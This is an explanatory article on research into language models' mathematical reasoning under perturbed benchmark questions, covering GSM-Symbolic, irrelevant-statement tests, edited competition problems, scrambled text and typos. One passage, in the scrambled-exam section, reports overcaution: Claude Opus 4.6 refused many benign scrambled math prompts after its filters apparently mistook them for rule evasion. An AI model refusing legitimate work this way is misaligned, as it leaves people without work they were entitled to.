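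Chance also affects the original score, since it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini answered 88 of them correctly. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates compatible with that result, and one standard way to calculate it is the Wilson score interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.88, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the range is about 80% to 93%. This includes the 82.1% the model scored on the new versions, so the 5.9-point drop could be due to chance.

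Ivanova and colleagues tested whether each of the 25 models had different success rates on the original and new questions. They used the usual 5% threshold, so a difference counted as significant if one at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the true success rates were equal. They found no significant difference for 21 models. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and an instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B did significantly worse on the new questions, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better.

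Two of those four results may come from an error in Apple's table. For five pairs of models, the table gives the base model and its instruction-trained version the same average and standard deviation on the new questions. These pairs include Gemma 7B, whose base version appears to drop from 50.0% to 25.6%, and Llama 3 8B, whose base version appears to rise from 61.0% to 74.6%. Models that scored differently on the original questions are unlikely to match to the decimal on the new ones. When another team ran the two base models again in 2026, Gemma 7B scored 47.7% on the new questions and Llama 3 8B scored 47.4%. The table most likely repeats the instruction-trained models' scores for the base models, which would mean that the study's largest drop and largest rise are not real.

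A lack of significant results for individual models does not rule out an overall drop, because a set of 100 questions can reliably detect only a large one. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also tested models together, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score changes by size and checks whether the falls outweigh the rises by more than chance would explain. They picked one model from each family or product line, seven in all, because related models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. With the largest models, six of the seven scores fell, and the difference was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. With the smallest models, five fell, and the evidence was weaker. They concluded that there was some weak evidence of a real decline, but that it did not show an inability to reason.

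### Larger numbers in the new versions

The new questions may also be slightly harder than the old ones. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), a later version of the same critique, compares the number ranges in the published toy template with the numbers in the original question.

| Quantity | Original number | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
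| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| Bouncy balls | 14 | 85 to 200 |
| Total toys | 62 | 100 to 500 |

The template cannot produce the original question, because the original total and the original number of bouncy balls are outside their ranges. Nearly every new version also has larger numbers, and small models make more mistakes with larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the original values met each template's conditions, but in this example the check evidently did not cover the ranges.

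To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues gave two models simple additions and measured how accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. They then predicted how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that included the original numbers. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points.

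This estimate probably overstates how often Phi-3.5-mini makes arithmetic errors. By this estimate, the model would get the arithmetic wrong about 13% of the time even with the smaller numbers, but it missed only 12% of the original questions for any reason. The estimate also covers only one template.

Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the new versions have more three-digit answers, but they argue that models can handle numbers of that size. They extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K, 98.3% on the new versions and 97.1% on the questions with two added clauses. Small differences like these add up over several steps. If a solution has four equations and any mistake makes it wrong, 95.7% of solutions would be free of arithmetic errors on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new versions, which could explain about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.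 On the questions with two added clauses, six equations at 97.1% would still leave 84% of solutions free of such errors, but the model scored 42%. Arithmetic alone therefore cannot explain why small models do so badly on these questions. But the added clauses make the problems harder for anyone, so a lower score is not in itself evidence of pattern matching.

### Apple's reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues responded in an appendix to a later version of their paper. They had tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from the original score, and found a significant difference for nearly every model they plotted, except Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The two teams disagree because this test treats the original score as exact. Averaging over 50 test sets gives Phi-3.5-mini's new score a standard error of about half a point, so its drop of 5.9 points looks very large. If the original score is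 treated as an estimate from a sample of 100 questions, its standard error is about 3 points and the drop no longer stands out. Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

Their main defence was that those assumptions are wrong for reasoning. They compare a model to a student who can do grade-school mathematics but not high-school mathematics. On a test with ten questions of each kind, the student scores 50%, but this does not mean the student has an even chance on each question. The student always solves the easy ones and never the hard ones. In the same way, they argue, a true reasoner that solves a question should solve it again when only the names change:

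P(new version correct | original correct) = 1

P(new version correct | original wrong) = 0

Gemma 2 9B did not behave like this, and the paper reports a similar pattern for other models. It acknowledges that people also make mistakes, but says these would probably be very rare on such simple problems. It leaves readers to decide which assumptions are better.

This argument about consistency is fair, because an average score hides inconsistency. A model that solves 82% of questions on every test set might be solving the same templates each time or different ones. But the argument is much weaker than the original claim. Inconsistent answers show that a model is not a perfect reasoner, but they would appear whether it was matching patterns or reasoning with occasional mistakes. It is also unclear how much inconsistency is too much without results from people on the same questions.

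### A second re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and so had the results for individual questions that Ivanova and colleagues had lacked. They left out the four OpenAI models, mainly because of cost, and one Phi model that they couldn't get to run.

They used a mixed-effects regression, a method that compares the new versions of each question with the original while allowing some questions to be harder than others. For each model, it estimates

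log(odds of a correct answer) = a + b × V + u

Here V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u is a separate adjustment for each template. The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. If b is negative, the model does worse on the new versions after allowing for each template's difficulty. The calculation was repeated up to 2,000 times for each model, each time on a random selection of the templates, to measure how certain the estimate was.

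Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. The change was significant for eight models, all of which scored lower. Phi-3.5-mini, one of the eight, dropped from 87.0% to 79.4%. For a given template, its odds of answering a new version correctly were about a third of its odds on the original. Comparing versions of the same question controls for differences in difficulty between templates, so it can detect a drop that Ivanova and colleagues' method would miss.

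With 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, only Phi-2's drop of 20.3 points remained significant. The other results also depended on the method. An earlier version of the analysis, which fitted the regression once instead of resampling, found significant results for two more models.

Even so, 19 of the 20 scores fell. Długosz and colleagues emphasise that most of the individual drops are not significant, but this many would be very unlikely if the models were independent and each score were equally likely to rise or fall. The models are not independent, since many belong to the same families and all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions are slightly easier than their new versions, scores would tend to drop even if no model had seen the originals in training.

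Długosz and colleagues extracted the whole numbers from both sets and found a clear shift towards larger values in the new questions, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had written. They then measured the overall size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. The total is 5.1 for the original toy question, which contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 7.4 for the version with 71, 47, 30 and 238.

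When they added this measure to the regression, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models, including Phi-3.5-mini. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated odds of answering a new version correctly rose from about a third of its odds on the original to 0.59 of them. A gap that size would still matter if it were real, but it is not statistically distinguishable from no gap.

### Different reasons for failing

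Długosz and colleagues next changed the eight solved examples in the prompt to find out why those eight models did worse. Two versions reworded the solutions, and one of these also listed the given quantities before solving the problem. Two others asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran, so the model had to set up the calculation but not carry it out.

With the standard prompt, Phi-2's score had dropped from 60.0% on the original questions to 39.7% on the new ones. When it wrote programs in the simpler of the two code formats, it scored 63.0% on the original questions and 66.6% on the new ones. The drop, the largest in the study, therefore seems to come mostly from arithmetic. But Phi-2 also made other kinds of mistakes. One question asked for the cost of hiring a car from 3 PM to 9 PM, with one free hour, a first paid hour at $13 and later hours at twice that price. The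 answer is $117. Phi-2 doubled the price every hour and continued past the fortieth hour.

Gemma 2B still did worse on the new questions when the examples were only reworded, but not when they listed the quantities first. The researchers think the model had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. Llama 3 8B often returned an empty answer with the reworded examples, and its score on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% or less. The researchers compare this to a person failing to do two tasks at once, since the model had to follow an unfamiliar format while solving the problem.

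For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a model trained for mathematics, the drop appeared only with the standard prompt, and larger numbers did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed this explanation for language models in general, but here it fits two of the 20 models tested. Długosz and colleagues present all of their diagnoses as hypotheses because they observed only the models' answers, not their internal processes. They also could not rule out that some models are simply very sensitive to format.

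Arithmetic errors cannot always be cleanly separated from reasoning errors. In the problem with 238 toys, Mistral 7B Instruct made an arithmetic slip when it added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and responded that the problem must contain an error. Subtracting in the wrong order is a mistake in setting up the problem, and correct addition would not have fixed it. Długosz and colleagues also cite work by Shrestha, Kim and Ross, who found that putting much larger numbers in GSM8K problems often disrupted the reasoning too, so access to a calculator may not be enough.

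Their rerun also gives a rough measure of the consistency that Apple's researchers had asked for. Gemma 2 27B got every version right or every version wrong on 56% of the templates, compared with 33% for Phi-3.5-mini and 10% for Gemma 7B. A model would score 100% on this measure if it solved every question or failed every question. Gemma 2 27B solved about 88% of the questions, so it must have gotten every version right on most of its consistent templates.

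### Frontier models

The re-evaluation by Długosz and colleagues covered only the older open-weight models from the original study, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, reports a March 2026 test of GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used 1,000 of Apple's published questions, ten from each template, as the baseline for an experiment on irrelevant statements. The post describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are close to the maximum.

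That test did not measure a drop, because it did not compare the new versions with the original 100 questions. But a model that solves nearly all of the new versions can have dropped only slightly. GPT-4o's drop was already small in 2024. Among the OpenAI models in Apple's study, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview each lost 3.3 points, GPT-4o lost 0.1 and o1-mini gained 1.5, and Ivanova and colleagues found none of these changes significant.

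The newer scores are weaker evidence than they would have been in 2024, because Apple put the templates and the generated questions online, which exposes them to the same risk of contamination as GSM8K. Researchers can generate new versions from the templates, but only the names and numbers would be new, so a model could still have learned the steps for each of the 100 problems.

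## Adding an irrelevant statement to a problem

Researchers can also keep a problem's original details and add a statement that doesn't affect the answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted single irrelevant sentences into 100 GSM8K training problems to create GSM-IC, a test of 58,052 questions. Working step by step, OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.4% of a 4,000-question sample, compared with 95.0% of the original problems.

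Mirzadeh and colleagues used this idea in the last experiment of their 2024 Apple study. Their version, GSM-NoOp, takes the GSM-Symbolic templates and adds a statement that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Even the study's statistical critics accept that the resulting drops in accuracy are real, though the cause is disputed.

### The kiwi problem

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The solver must find how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

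Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models tended to turn statements into operations in this way. For example, models often treated a mention of a discount as a multiplication, whatever the context. The table shows some of the scores, in percent, on template questions with and without an added statement.

| Model | Without statement | With statement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 41.4 | 11.2 | 30.2 |
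| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of over 65 points, is for Phi-3-mini and is measured from its score of 83.7% on the full GSM8K test. The 62.7-point drop in the table is a fairer measure because it compares two sets of questions made from the same templates.

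In the ICLR Blogposts version of their critique, Ivanova and colleagues repeated their tests on these scores. Every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp than on GSM8K. When they compared seven models from different families, the p-value was 0.016, the lowest the test can give for that many models, because all seven scores fell.

Mirzadeh and colleagues observed that newer models lost more points than older ones. This is partly because weak models had fewer points to lose. Phi-2 lost about as many points as GPT-4o, but it kept only 27% of its score when the statements were added, compared with 66% for GPT-4o and 83% for o1-preview. Taken at face value, the results show a serious weakness that was smaller in the strongest models of the time.

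### Worked examples that did not help

To see whether better examples would restore accuracy, the researchers replaced the eight solved problems in their standard prompt in two ways.

In one test, all eight examples were versions of the question being tested, with different numbers and no irrelevant statement. The model only had to repeat the same steps, but the scores of the main models stayed within their normal variation. In the other test, the examples were eight different GSM-NoOp questions with solutions that ignored the added statement. Llama 3 8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

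Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models had a deeper reasoning problem that examples could not fix. The Los Angeles Times went further in *These Apple researchers just proved that AI bots can't think* (2024), reporting that the researchers had asked whether models truly understand mathematical concepts and had answered no.

The results of the first test fit poorly with the claim that models only match patterns, because a pattern matcher shown eight solutions to the same question should do well. Ivanova and colleagues suggested that the results might instead show models struggling to match patterns in the prompt. Some weaker models did score much higher with these examples, which Mirzadeh and colleagues called notable but did not explain. A simpler possibility is that models take the remark about small kiwis as a new condition, and eight examples without such a remark give them no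 reason to ignore it. The second test is better evidence for Apple's view because its examples did show that the extra statement should be ignored, but the paper describes its results for only two models.

Shi and colleagues had more success. When they put an irrelevant sentence in the one solved example they gave Codex, its score rose from 72.4% to 76.8%. Telling it to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised the score to 77.8%. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it more, to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 attempts was correct for 99.7% of the questions, so Codex could nearly always find the right solution but did not do so reliably.

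Training may help too. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems from graphs of reasoning steps, which let them control exactly what irrelevant material each problem contained. This material led the models they tested to make mistakes both in choosing steps and in arithmetic. But training on problems with strong distractors improved results, including on kinds of problem outside the training set. This counts against Apple's claim that the weakness is too deep for such training to fix.

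### Whether an added statement invites use

People rarely mention a number for no reason, especially in a school problem, so a solver who reads that five kiwis were small may assume that the writer wanted them left out. On this view, the model that answers 185 has guessed what the question means, and its arithmetic and logic may be fine.

Three of Apple's published examples show that this defence works better for some questions than for others. In the kiwi problem it is possible but strained, because there is no mention in the text of Oliver throwing any fruit away.

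The defence is stronger for a problem about a café where a loaf costs $9 and a muffin costs $3. The solver must find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $90 − $30 = $60, but both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39. The buyers still have to pay for what they donate, but the word "if" ties the donation to the question, so a careful person might well wonder whether the writer wanted the cost of what was left.

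In one problem about school supplies, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19. The problem adds that prices were 10% lower last year and asks what he should pay now. The answer is $291, since last year's prices are irrelevant. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what the supplies would have cost last year.

GSM-IC provides a test of the defence on older models, because some of its added sentences have nothing to do with the problem. One question asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for the rides at a fair, and an off-topic insertion gives somebody's shoe size. Codex solved 80.7% of the questions with off-topic sentences and 63.1% of those with on-topic ones. The difference fits the idea that models tend to use added statements that seem plausible. But a sensible reader would not use a shoe size to count tickets, and Codex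 still scored well below its 95.0% on the original problems.

Part of that remaining gap arises because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Some of the original successes were therefore probably lucky and would have disappeared with any change to the text. On a wider set of GSM8K problems, the same prompt scored 60.3%. The individual mistakes are harder to excuse. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, so she spends $48 a year on soap. The irrelevant statement is that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. One of Codex's solutions applied the neighbour's ten months to Maria's soap and got $960. Misreading the writer's intentions can't explain that answer, so Codex at least was sometimes plainly confused.

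### The 2026 replication

Whether later models make the same kind of mistake is less clear. Benjamin Sturgeon, who published his test questions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, ran the March 2026 test of GPT-4o and two newer Claude models to find out. He used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper came out. Apple had never released GSM-NoOp, so he had to make his own version:

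- Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one irrelevant but plausible numerical statement for each of 1,000 published GSM-Symbolic questions, using Apple's three printed examples as a guide. After he dropped malformed ones, 945 remained.
- Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each labelled every statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant.
- For the main results, he kept only the questions that GPT-5.5 had labelled truly irrelevant. There were 117, or 12.4%.

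One statement that passed described a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller order. Another was that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. One that failed was that three of a basketball player's baskets had later been confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers, which could change his total.

Scores on the unaudited questions fell by almost as much as Apple had reported. Scores on the 117 questions that passed the audit fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically significant. Sturgeon concluded that the models had made a reasonable inference from ambiguous questions, and that the test provides little evidence about whether they can reason.

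The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because Apple tested the same model, so progress since 2024 cannot explain why its drop almost disappeared. The prompt cannot explain it either, since Sturgeon used the same eight solved examples as Apple, none of which contained a deliberate distraction. The models could ignore an extra number when it was clearly irrelevant.

### Weaknesses of the replication

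The replication does not show that Apple's own questions were faulty. A similar drop on the unaudited set is some evidence that the two sets were alike, but different faults can produce drops of the same size. Some of Sturgeon's unaudited statements changed the correct answer, so a model that used them was right but was marked wrong. Nobody outside Apple can check how many questions in GSM-NoOp have this problem.

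A language model also wrote the statements, and language models judged them. If models share a tendency to treat every number as important, even where people would not, a model auditing the questions would label as ambiguous the ones that other models get wrong. Removing those questions would then make the drop disappear whether or not they were fair. GPT-5.5 rejected a statement that bags had held 8 kilograms last season and another that gave last month's sale price, though many people would probably find both irrelevant to a question about the present. It accepted a statement that a worker had taken three days off in an earlier month, which seems no clearer.

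The two auditors often disagreed. Claude Opus would have kept 36% of the questions, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Sturgeon measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The auditors' kappa was 0.32, which is low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If this kappa measures agreement on whether to keep or reject each question, the auditors agreed on about 73% of the questions, compared with 61% expected by chance. Much of the disagreement would then come from GPT-5.5 being stricter, since two auditors who keep such different shares of the questions cannot have a kappa above about 0.40. The drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Claude Opus approved, so the main finding does not depend on which auditor is right.

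The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. A score of 95% on 117 questions has a margin of error of about four points in either direction, and more if the model tends to get questions from the same template right or wrong together. A real drop of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed, though a drop of 32 points, like the one Apple reported for GPT-4o, would have shown up.

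### What a decisive test would need

The most useful addition would be people's answers to the same questions. If nearly everyone says that Oliver has 190 kiwis and a model says 185, the model has made a mistake that few people make. If people are divided, the question is ambiguous and should not count against the model. People's answers would also show how much distraction is normal. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems.

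The test should include Apple's original questions, because the disputed claims are about them. For new questions, several people should judge whether each added statement is irrelevant before any model attempts the questions. With scores near 95%, about 1,800 questions would reduce the margin of error to one percentage point, provided they come from many different problems rather than a few templates.

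Sturgeon graded only the last number in each response, which he describes as Apple's method. A model that answered 190 and added that the total would be 185 without the small kiwis would therefore get no credit, even though it had understood the question better than one that answered only 190.

Finally, each model should answer the questions both with and without a warning that some of the information may not matter, as Ivanova and colleagues proposed. A model that answers 185 without the warning and 190 with it can identify the size of the kiwis as irrelevant, and probably subtracted the smaller ones because it interpreted the remark about size as an instruction to do so. If it still answers 185 with the warning, and people do not, ambiguity is no longer a good explanation for the error.

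## Changing the method a problem needs, or the format of its text

A model that has memorized the steps of a word problem can still use them when only the names and numbers change, or when the problem gains an irrelevant statement. Researchers have tested whether models recognize that a familiar method no longer applies by editing problems so that the method gives the wrong answer. In one edited problem, several people share a batch of cookies, but one of them takes a double portion.

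Other researchers have kept the mathematics the same and scrambled the text. Both kinds of study report large drops in mathematics scores, but a model that fails on scrambled text may not have parsed the question.

### Adding in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) took 11 tasks that language models were thought to do well and changed one of the usual assumptions behind each. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 27 and 35, a solver first adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine with three left over, and so writes 3 and carries 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. A solver who carries at ten out of habit gets 62.

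A model might fail because it does not understand what base 9 is. To check for this, the researchers also asked which number comes after a given one (in base 9, 30 follows 28). The table shows the results, in percent, for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models they tested. For the additions, the prompt asked it to work step by step.

| Base | Next number | Addition, no examples | Addition, 16 examples |
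|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most base-9 additions wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that unusual bases might be inherently harder, which would lower scores even for a model with a general method. The difference between bases 8 and 9 is better evidence of memorization. Addition should be about equally hard in both, but GPT-4 did much better in base 8, which is common in computing and so probably more common in its training data.

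Worked examples closed most of the gap, so GPT-4's low score without them did not show that it couldn't add in base 9. Other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 was 87.8% accurate at judging whether chess openings were legal, but only 53.6% accurate when the knights and bishops swapped starting places, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in a model. They also found that models with higher scores on the usual tasks tended to do better on the altered ones, and warned against dismissing ordinary benchmarks.

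### Small edits to competition problems

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard version of each of 279 of its hardest problems, changing the wording as little as possible. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one. Both versions have a different answer from the original, and a second annotator checked each version. The researchers did not let the models run code, because a short program that tries every possibility would solve many of the problems.

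One original problem asks for the probability that three people picked at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups qualify, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The person in the middle seat now has to present second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three must sit together, then gave the original problem's answer of 1/12. It solved the problem in half of 20 attempts.

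The researchers tested 18 models. The table shows some of their scores, in percent. The first three are reasoning models.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit | Drop, original to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 25.8 |
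| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 11.8 |

Simple edits usually made little difference to scores. MetaMath-13B, a model trained for mathematics, was a clear exception. On problems from MATH's public training set, it scored 32.3% on the originals and 7.3% on the versions with simple edits, which suggests that it had memorized many of the originals.

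All 18 models did worse on the hard edits, but those edits also made the problems harder. The annotators sometimes raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number so large that trying every case was no longer practical. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), a later study of altered numbers, also describes the hard versions as more complex. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that models were applying memorized methods.

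### Signs of a memorized method

Huang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of memorization in problems where a model solved the original or simple version but not the hard one. They compared the wrong solution with the correct solutions to the easier versions. They examined 20 errors by each model and estimated that memorization caused 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If 40% held for all 60 of o1-mini's errors on the hard problems, memorization would explain about 9 of the 16 points it lost. But with a sample of only 20 errors, o1-mini's true share could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

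What counts as memorization is also debatable. One original problem asked for all whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the hard version changed the equation and asked for only the smallest. o1-mini found both solutions, 10 and 13, and sometimes gave both instead of just 10. The researchers attribute this to memory of the original request. But the model had solved the new equation correctly, so its mistake was either misreading the question or losing track of part of it by the end.

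In a second check, which needed no judgement, the researchers counted how often a wrong answer to the hard version was the right answer to the original. This was true of 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors and of less than 10% of errors for 15 of the 18 models. The check misses many uses of an unsuitable method, since these usually give some other wrong answer. The models were also not copying old solutions word for word. The researchers found only one case, from Gemma 2 9B, of identical responses to the original and the edited problem.

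Finally, the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the simple versions rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. On the hard versions, the example helped with some problems and led to wrong answers on others. o1-mini solved 24 problems it had missed before and missed 24 it had solved, so its score did not change. Some of those answers would probably have changed on a second run anyway, since o1-mini did not answer consistently. Still, the contrast between simple and hard versions is consistent with models tending to follow a familiar solution without checking that it applies.

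### Scrambled exam problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept the mathematics the same. They applied 13 transformations to the text of the AIME 2024 and 2025 exams:

- Substitution: the text gains double negatives, swaps words for their opposites or wraps them in symbols.
- Mixing: two problems alternate by line, word or character, and the model must solve only the first.
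- Reversal: the sentences, the words or the letters within each word appear in reverse order.
- Grids: the text zigzags across several rows, runs back and forth or up and down, or follows the edge of a rectangle.

Beth's problem might begin "hteB sekab ruof sehctab" when the letters of each word are reversed. The prompt explained how to undo every transformation except the double negatives, which need no decoding. A person with pen and paper could recover the original text each time.

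The researchers tested eight reasoning models. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the five open-weight models, average drops reached 54%, and some transformations reduced a model's score to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mainly because it refused many prompts and the benchmark counted refusals as errors. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it reads or reasons.

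Models process text as tokens instead of letters, and scrambling breaks familiar words into unusual pieces. The direction of the text also affects scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on AIME 2024 when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. Qwen3-30B's score fell from 16% to about 1% with the same change.

The benchmark grades only the final answer, so a low score could mean that a model failed to decode the text or that it decoded the text but couldn't solve the problem. Asking the model only to write out the original question would help separate the two, much as Wu and colleagues' counting check did for base 9. Responses also had a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the researchers counted unfinished ones as failures. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens and got nothing right, so many of its attempts may have reached the limit.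 High scores are ambiguous too, because the exams were already public and a model that decoded part of a problem might have recognized the rest.

### Several problems in one prompt

To remove decoding from the test, Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, which have 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem the more problems they had to solve before it. The frontier models lost less accuracy, but because of the cost, the researchers tested them only with one and four problems per prompt.

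The researchers attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In the open-weight models they examined, the middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while the model solved the last one. This shows that the earlier problems still influence the model, but not that they caused the errors. Whatever the cause, benchmarks that put each question in a separate prompt would not detect this weakness.

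### Typing errors

Two studies from August 2026 damaged the text in more ordinary ways. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, swapped two neighbouring characters, or added fillers such as "um". The table shows GSM8K scores, in percent, when typing errors affected one word in ten.

| Model | Clean text | Wrong keys | Swapped characters |
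|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 97 | 93 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on high | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 81 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 72.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7 | 27.6 | 20.1 |

Fillers had little effect on the four small models. GPT-5.4 did worse on the damaged text with reasoning on than off, and the researchers suggest that a longer chain of steps spreads an early misreading. But they tested the OpenAI models on only 100 questions from each benchmark, so the 9-point difference for swapped characters could be due to chance.

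Some of these errors also change the problem. If a swap turns Beth's 16 people into 61, no reader could recover the original number, and a model that correctly solves the new problem gets no credit. Across the four small models, swaps made 77% of previously correct answers wrong when they affected a number and 33% when they did not. The 77% therefore partly reflects a fault in the test, though the 33% does show a real weakness in reading.

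*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) avoided this fault by rejecting any altered problem that did not keep its original numbers. The study changed the 100 GSM8K problems behind Apple's templates in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity, for a total of 4,473 tests. It counted a model as "collapsed" at the first level where its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems, which would be 72% for a model that started at 90%.

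The four models were o4-mini, a reasoning model on its default settings; Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no reasoning setting stated; and two ordinary models, GPT-4o-mini and the small open-weight Phi-4-mini. Only Phi-4-mini collapsed under typing errors, at the second level. None collapsed when the problem was reworded or laid out differently. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when irrelevant sentences or a lot of background detail were added. These comparisons are not entirely fair, because the prompts differed and only GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini wrote out their working.

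Performance collapsed for all four models when the prompt added instructions that conflicted with the task, though for o4-mini and Gemini this happened only at the highest level. The models also had trouble with problems that had no valid answer. The prompt told them to point out impossible premises, but Phi-4-mini did so only 47% of the time, and o4-mini, Gemini and GPT-4o-mini only 7% to 8%. When they failed to do so, the models usually read the numbers correctly and did the arithmetic without questioning whether the problem made sense. This is closer to applying a familiar method where it doesn't fit than to misreading a typo.

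### Where frontier models are stronger

Changing the method a problem needs tests reasoning better than scrambling its text, provided that researchers can separate errors caused by misapplied methods from those caused by extra difficulty. Scrambled text tests reasoning only if the model can first recover the question. The 2026 frontier models have their clearest advantage in this reading step. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could decode most of the transformations that smaller models failed on.

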